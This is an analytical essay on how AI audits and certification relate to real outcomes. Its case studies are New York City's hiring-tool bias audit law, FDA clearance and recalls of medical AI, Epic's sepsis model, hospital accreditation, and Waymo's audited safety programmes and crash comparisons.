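AI certification is voluntary, but New York City requires bias audits of some of the software that employers use to screen job applicants. The City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to use this software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

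### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

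Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight and a written test and an interview 30% each. The second doesn't need one because it gives the score 30% and the interview 40%.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or software vendor, or hold a significant financial interest in either. But the audited company can still choose and pay the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat.

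The employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each group of applicants. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These applicants may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The Rules of the City of New York set the amounts at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although they find the law unclear on whether violations are also counted per tool or per applicant.

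### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a program selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interviews, the rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is

$$\frac{24/80}{40/100} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

At the men's rate, the program would have selected 32 women instead of 24. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But with so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

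Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. In the department's example audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, so the ratio describes decisions that affected people. It comes closer to measuring outcomes than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which examines procedures. But it does not show whether the program selects people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, and so would one that wrongly rejected equal shares of the best men and women. The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a program could reject every applicant over 50, or everyone with a speech impediment, and still have perfect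 ratios.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all of them are men.

The ratio can also improve without helping anyone. If the program in the first example selected only 32 men and the same 24 women, the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.94.

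### Who posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job applicant might. From late October to early November 2023, they searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

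| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers drew it from a list to which they had added employers already known to have posted audits, so the share of all the city's employers that have posted audits may be lower. On the other hand, the study may have missed some notices, because the students did not apply for jobs and could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

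The study found no posted audit for 95% of these employers, but it can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software at all, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may have had an audit and hidden the result, which would be a violation. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

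The law was also supposed to help applicants avoid biased tools, but the students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes in its article *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may choose not to publish them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

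*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found less favourable results, with 53% having at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one places it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

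Many of the ratios are also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the program in the earlier example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the program rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 24 in 100 and the ratio to 0.60. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28% under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

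Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report its selection rate. In one of the department's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, who make up 17 of 2,571 applicants. An auditor could omit that ratio and publish a table with every ratio shown above 0.8. The exemption has some justification, since selecting one more of those 17 women would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, but it means the audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

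Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rule allows test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had made up applicants and given them scores from a random number generator. Random scores do not systematically favour men or women, so these audits could not detect bias in the hiring software.

The law also lets employers pool their data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appear to share some of the same results, so a reader cannot tell how JetBlue's own applicants fared. Pooling makes the samples larger, but employers can set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so a pooled ratio may not be accurate for any of them.

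Part of the problem is that the city left auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Auditors also calculate the ratios differently. More than half of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identify the law's metrics and the reliability of the data as problems. They work for Eticas, which has developed software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest.

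### The state reviews the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

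*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducts bias audits, including those of the HireVue tools. The 17 are potential violations, and some companies may account for more than one, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also left out every employer that had published nothing, and those employers are likely to have the most serious violations.

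The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state's test calls to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also have little reason to complain about software if nobody has told them it rejected them.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first claim is weak, because a system that loses most complaints would produce little evidence even if many employers broke the law. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to look for violations proactively, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

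Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list any automated employment decision tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public.

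New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in municipal hiring. The law does not cover private employers. It requires a report within three months of the study's completion but sets no deadline for the study.

### Did hiring become fairer?

No study appears to have measured whether audited tools became less discriminatory or whether applicants fared better. Wright and colleagues say gaps in public information make it impossible to know whether the law reduced or increased discrimination.

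Successive audits of the same tool offer limited evidence of whether it changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the later reports used data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they could not show a change. Others used newer data but did not record whether the vendor had updated the tool.

The law may also have affected applicants by discouraging employers from using hiring software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Its New York applicants may be better or worse off, since the law doesn't require audits of the people who now read their CVs.

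A proper test would need the number of people from each group who applied, passed the software's screening, got an interview and received an offer, both before and after the first audit. It would also need the version of the tool, the type of job and the cut-off score. Employers that published nothing would have to supply the same figures, or the study would cover only those willing to show their results. Jobs at the same companies in other cities could serve as a comparison group, though an employer that fixes a tool for New York may fix it everywhere. To learn whether the software chooses well, researchers would also need to track how the people hired perform.

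A study would need fewer observations here than for serious AI incidents. If men's selection rate stayed at 40% and women's rose from 30% to 34%, the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.85. By the formula used earlier for incident rates, a study would need about 2,100 women before the change and 2,100 after. A large employer may receive that many applications in a few months. The main obstacle is that employers and vendors hold the records and have no duty to share them.

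### A starting point for regulators and lawsuits

Supporters can fairly say that a published ratio is useful even without a passing score. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a program treated everyone else, and federal regulators would normally learn this only by pursuing a complaint. A ratio of 0.75 on a company's website gives both a reason to ask for more information. The New York City Council expressly preserved applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. Published audits also let outsiders discover the random test scores and helped the state's auditors find potential violations the city had missed.

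A discrimination case can cost an employer far more than the fines for not posting an audit, so a lawyer may advise a client with a poor result to keep it private. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, although it may have stopped using the tool. If employers with poor results are the most likely to withhold them, regulators and plaintiffs will have the least information about the cases that most need attention.

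Published audits may not help much in court. A ratio pooled across employers does not show what one employer did, and 62% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did not identify the job. The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep them in a public archive with a version number for each tool. The archive would stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but the regulator could catch employers that submit nothing only if it could find out who uses the software.

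Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In New York City, by contrast, an employer whose software discriminates can still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the audit results that show it.

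## Medical AI: clearance, clinical validation and recalls

New York lets employers use a hiring tool whatever its audit shows, but a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell AI for diagnosing patients in the United States. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to TechTarget. Most of them analyse medical images.

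### How a device reaches the market

Nearly all of these devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. For example, a company with software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans would pick an earlier product with the same purpose. It would then show that its own product is as safe and effective, and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question. The evidence may be a test on a few hundred stored scans labelled by radiologists. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

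The 510(k) route does not require prospective testing, in which researchers follow patients from the start of a study, so many AI devices go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation. The FDA may also have cleared the predicate (the existing device a new one is compared with) by comparing it with a still older product, so a long chain of devices can reach the market without a clinical trial of any of them.

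FDA clearance covers one product and its stated purpose. In American health care, "accreditation" usually means that an outside organisation has inspected and approved a hospital or company, much as a certification body approves a factory's management system. An accredited hospital can still buy poor software or misuse a cleared device.

### Recalls of cleared devices

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a faulty device or removes it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), some of which were recalled many times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

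About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That figure may overstate how early recalls happen, because a device cleared in late 2023 could only have been recalled within its first year. After adjusting for how long each device had been on sale, Lee and colleagues estimated that manufacturers recall 3.4% of devices within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk still falls in the first year.

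The researchers read the FDA's public summaries to see whether each device had been clinically validated, meaning tested on patient data. After they adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past records and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

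In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 903 devices with a different statistical method and found a similar gap in the raw figures.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
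| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The link between clinical studies and recalls became much weaker once the researchers adjusted for other differences, including hardware, which Lee and colleagues had not done. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none. The uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the gap between them. Hardware mattered more, which is unsurprising because a scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to its AI.

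However, this adjustment may go too far, because the model also adjusts for problems reported after a device went on sale. If weak testing lets a fault through, and the fault leads to complaints and then a recall, adjusting for the complaints removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Their method also deliberately pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, which is prudent with 43 recalls and more than 30 variables but can hide a moderate effect.

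### Recalls depend on use and on who is watching

Neither study adjusted recall counts for the number of patients, and a widely used program is more likely to be recalled than an equally safe one that few hospitals use. This could explain why Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. These companies may sell more units, which gives more doctors the chance to notice a fault. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that investors may press them to launch products too early.

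A recall also requires somebody to find the fault and act on it. Ren and colleagues searched both an American database of problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. Some of those 826 are probably safe, and others may have faults that nobody has reported. A company that monitors its product closely may recall it sooner than a careless rival. Lee and colleagues' data also leave out faults that a company fixes through a software update it does not label a recall.

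Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, such as staff using the software in ways the manufacturer had not expected. A clinical study might have revealed some of these problems, but only if it observed staff at work, which a test on stored scans does not do.

"No reported validation" partly measures disclosure, because a company may have tested its device without the public summary mentioning it. Reported studies can also lack detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical studies for 13 recalled devices, but details of the study design for only four. The recall data therefore give a hospital some reason to prefer a device with a published clinical study, but they do not show that requiring such studies would prevent recalls.

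### Epic's sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a more direct example of what a test on real patients can reveal. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction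 Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for the same model, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about one in eight of whom had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap comes from how each side counted correct predictions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called this method imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by picking up on that suspicion. The Michigan team therefore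 ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Results at one university hospital may not hold elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model may have worked as Epic advertised at some hospitals and been useless at others, and no hospital could have known which without testing it on its own patients.

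Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version performed better than the first at every site, and its AUCs broadly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The table shows its performance when each site's alert threshold is set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

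| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test | Share caught if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The test left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was ready, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. This is reasonable for judging how the model performs when used as Epic advises, but the last column is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will set off an alert in time.

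Even the new version raises many false alarms. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will occur within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly at another. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

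Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model reduced deaths. Accurate warnings help patients only if staff act on them and would not have acted without them.

### Certificates for hospitals that use AI

Tools bought from outside suppliers may never get consistent outside review, a gap that two new American schemes address. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops AI guidance with health systems and technology companies. The document advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool, to keep testing it after installation, and to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body. It also recommends checking tools that influence treatment more often than those that handle paperwork.

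The Joint Commission turned this work into a voluntary certificate in June 2026. The certificate covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and training and transparency. It does not validate or certify individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

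URAC, a nonprofit, accredits both users and developers of medical AI. Its standards, listed in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026), require users to test a tool in their own setting and verify that it suits their patients. Developers must test products before release and deal with false findings and "drift", the loss of accuracy as patients or data change. Three companies received the first accreditations in August 2026. According to *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026), the review led one of them, RediMinds, to write rules about employees' use of unapproved AI tools.

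URAC makes incompatible claims about its accreditation. Its website warns that accreditation "does not certify" the safety or effectiveness of an AI system, but its chief executive, Griffin, told state insurance legislators that accreditation helps hospitals demonstrate that their AI tools "are safe, ethical and effective". The website is the better guide for buyers because URAC's standards concern procedures.

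Both schemes include patient outcomes as something for hospitals to monitor. In its guidance, the Joint Commission tells them to assess outcomes relevant to each tool, and a hospital that did this properly would soon discover if a sepsis model was missing two-thirds of cases. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, neither scheme's published list of standards sets a maximum rate of missed diagnoses or requires patients' health to improve.

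### Do patients do better in accredited hospitals?

Both AI schemes are too new to have outcome data, but the Joint Commission has accredited whole hospitals for decades. American hospitals need approval from an accreditor or state inspectors to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. About three-quarters pay an accreditor. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using more than 4 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over.

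| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and in patients' ratings were statistically significant under the study's strict thresholds. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors also had similar death rates. Lam and colleagues write that inspectors look mainly at structures and processes, and less at whether a hospital gets good results. State agencies inspect hospitals too, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and cannot show what would happen without any.

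*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), a column in the surgeons' magazine ACS Bulletin, objects that the accredited and state-inspected hospitals were too different to compare. The accredited group included 216 major teaching hospitals, while the state-inspected group had none. Teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing data did not record how ill each patient was. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and patients' other diseases, but this may not have been enough to make the groups comparable.

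The column then uses the same comparison to credit Joint Commission hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths, which is 0.4% of 3 million patients. The study's confidence interval gives a range of about 3,000 to 24,000. These figures represent lives saved only if accreditation caused the difference, and larger urban hospitals may have lower death rates for other reasons.

Other research is more favourable to accreditation. The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits and none reported overall harm. Some of these studies compared hospitals that met nearly all of an accreditor's standards with hospitals that met few, so good management could explain both the compliance and the lower death rates.

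*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) largely avoided this selection problem by comparing 1,984 hospitals with themselves over time. Patients admitted during an unannounced Joint Commission inspection were less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. Mortality returned to its earlier level once the inspectors left. Because hospitals didn't know when inspectors would come, they could hardly have arranged to admit healthier patients. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while inspectors were in the building.

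The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV, which inspects every year and requires ISO 9001 certification. Only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, differed significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

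### From accuracy to deaths

Testing on real patients showed hospitals what an inspection of their AI policies could not: how many cases Epic's model missed, how many of its alerts were false and how much both varied between hospitals. Epic's second version addressed several of the faults that outside researchers had found. The Joint Commission and URAC could add evidence from such tests to their governance checks by requiring hospitals to publish their local results, including missed cases and false alarms, as a condition of certification.

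Measuring the alerts' effect on deaths would require a trial that randomly assigns which patients' doctors receive them. About 12% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died within 30 days. To detect a drop to 10%, the trial would need about 3,800 sepsis patients per group, or 7,700 in all, according to the formula used earlier for incident rates. The four health systems recorded 7,401 sepsis patients in study periods that ranged from two months to about a year and a half. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals would stop doctors from carrying habits from one group to the other. This would require more patients, but hundreds of hospitals already run the software.

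## Driverless cars: audited safety programmes and counted crashes

The harm driverless cars cause is recorded, because crashes are visible and American regulators require companies to report them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Outside auditors have reviewed several of its safety programmes, and researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers.

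### What the auditors examined

Waymo's auditor is TÜV SÜD, the German company whose Brazilian subsidiary declared the Brumadinho dam stable. TÜV SÜD first reviewed how Waymo works with police, fire and ambulance crews. According to Waymo (2024), it found that this programme met an industry guideline. It also took part in closed-course tests, which confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests or failures.

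Press coverage claimed more than the review could support. Gizmodo's *Waymo says its cars are officially certified against crashing into emergency vehicles* presented a review of a programme as a guarantee about crashes.

Two more audits followed (Waymo, 2025). One covered remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information when it meets something unusual. TÜV SÜD reviewed training and watched the operation for several days. The other covered how Waymo manages its safety case, and the auditors read policies and interviewed staff. Both programmes passed. The audits produced evidence about process, and Waymo does not claim that TÜV SÜD measured how often remote staff make mistakes or the cars crash.

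### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver". The company breaks this into smaller claims about particular hazards, for instance that the car will not enter a lane closed for roadworks. For each claim it sets a criterion, presents test results and explains why the tests resemble the roads the car will drive on. A critic can look for the weakest step in the argument. A car may pass 500 tests with traffic cones, but the argument fails if road crews in the next city use barrels.

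UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover and how to assess it. It calls for independent assessment and on-road measurements that would reveal a false claim. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no maximum rate of harm. TÜV SÜD's audit instead used an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. Waymo says the audit examined how the company creates claims and chooses evidence. An auditor can approve that process without deciding whether the cars are safe enough.

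### 271 million miles

Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

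| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The Poisson intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of that row until it has the police report, and three crashes added late would lower the reduction to about 90%.

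Waymo's largest improvement over human drivers was at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was smaller for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these, compared with 169 expected.

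Waymo wrote this analysis, using methods from its own peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged left 736. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

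IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, that gives a rate 68% below the human rate, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% if the human rate is exact. The researchers judged each crash subjectively, but the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about twice as many Waymo crashes as they counted. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

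Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often. This suggests that in most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, another vehicle hits the Waymo.

The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo's hub reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies count different crashes over different periods, and they also use different human benchmarks. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The 90% reduction therefore depends on the much higher human crash rate in San Francisco. IIHS compared Waymo with the whole urban area and did not adjust for where the cars drove, which would understate Waymo's advantage if its cars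 drove mainly in the densest districts.

### Is the comparison fair?

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers or taxis.

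Insurance data can at least account for the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 90% fewer.

Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes they are thought not to report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

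Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

The limits on roads and weather are more serious. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and Waymo excludes freeways from it because the cars have driven too few miles on them. The results are therefore little guide to how safely the cars would drive in a Chicago blizzard or on a freeway at night. They also average over many versions of the software, so years of good driving could mask the effects of a faulty update for some time.

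Critics worry less about company-written studies now that IIHS has reached a similar result, but IIHS had to use Waymo's own count of its miles. The 68% reduction would disappear if Waymo had overstated that count about threefold.

### Recalls and investigations

Several of Waymo's known faults barely affect its crash totals. In December 2025 it issued a recall, in the form of a software update, because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and nobody can say who does it more without a rate per mile for both. But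 the incidents after the update are good evidence that it did not fully solve the problem.

Roadworks caused similar trouble. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes a recall that June. Five months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and that it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it reviewed its performance.

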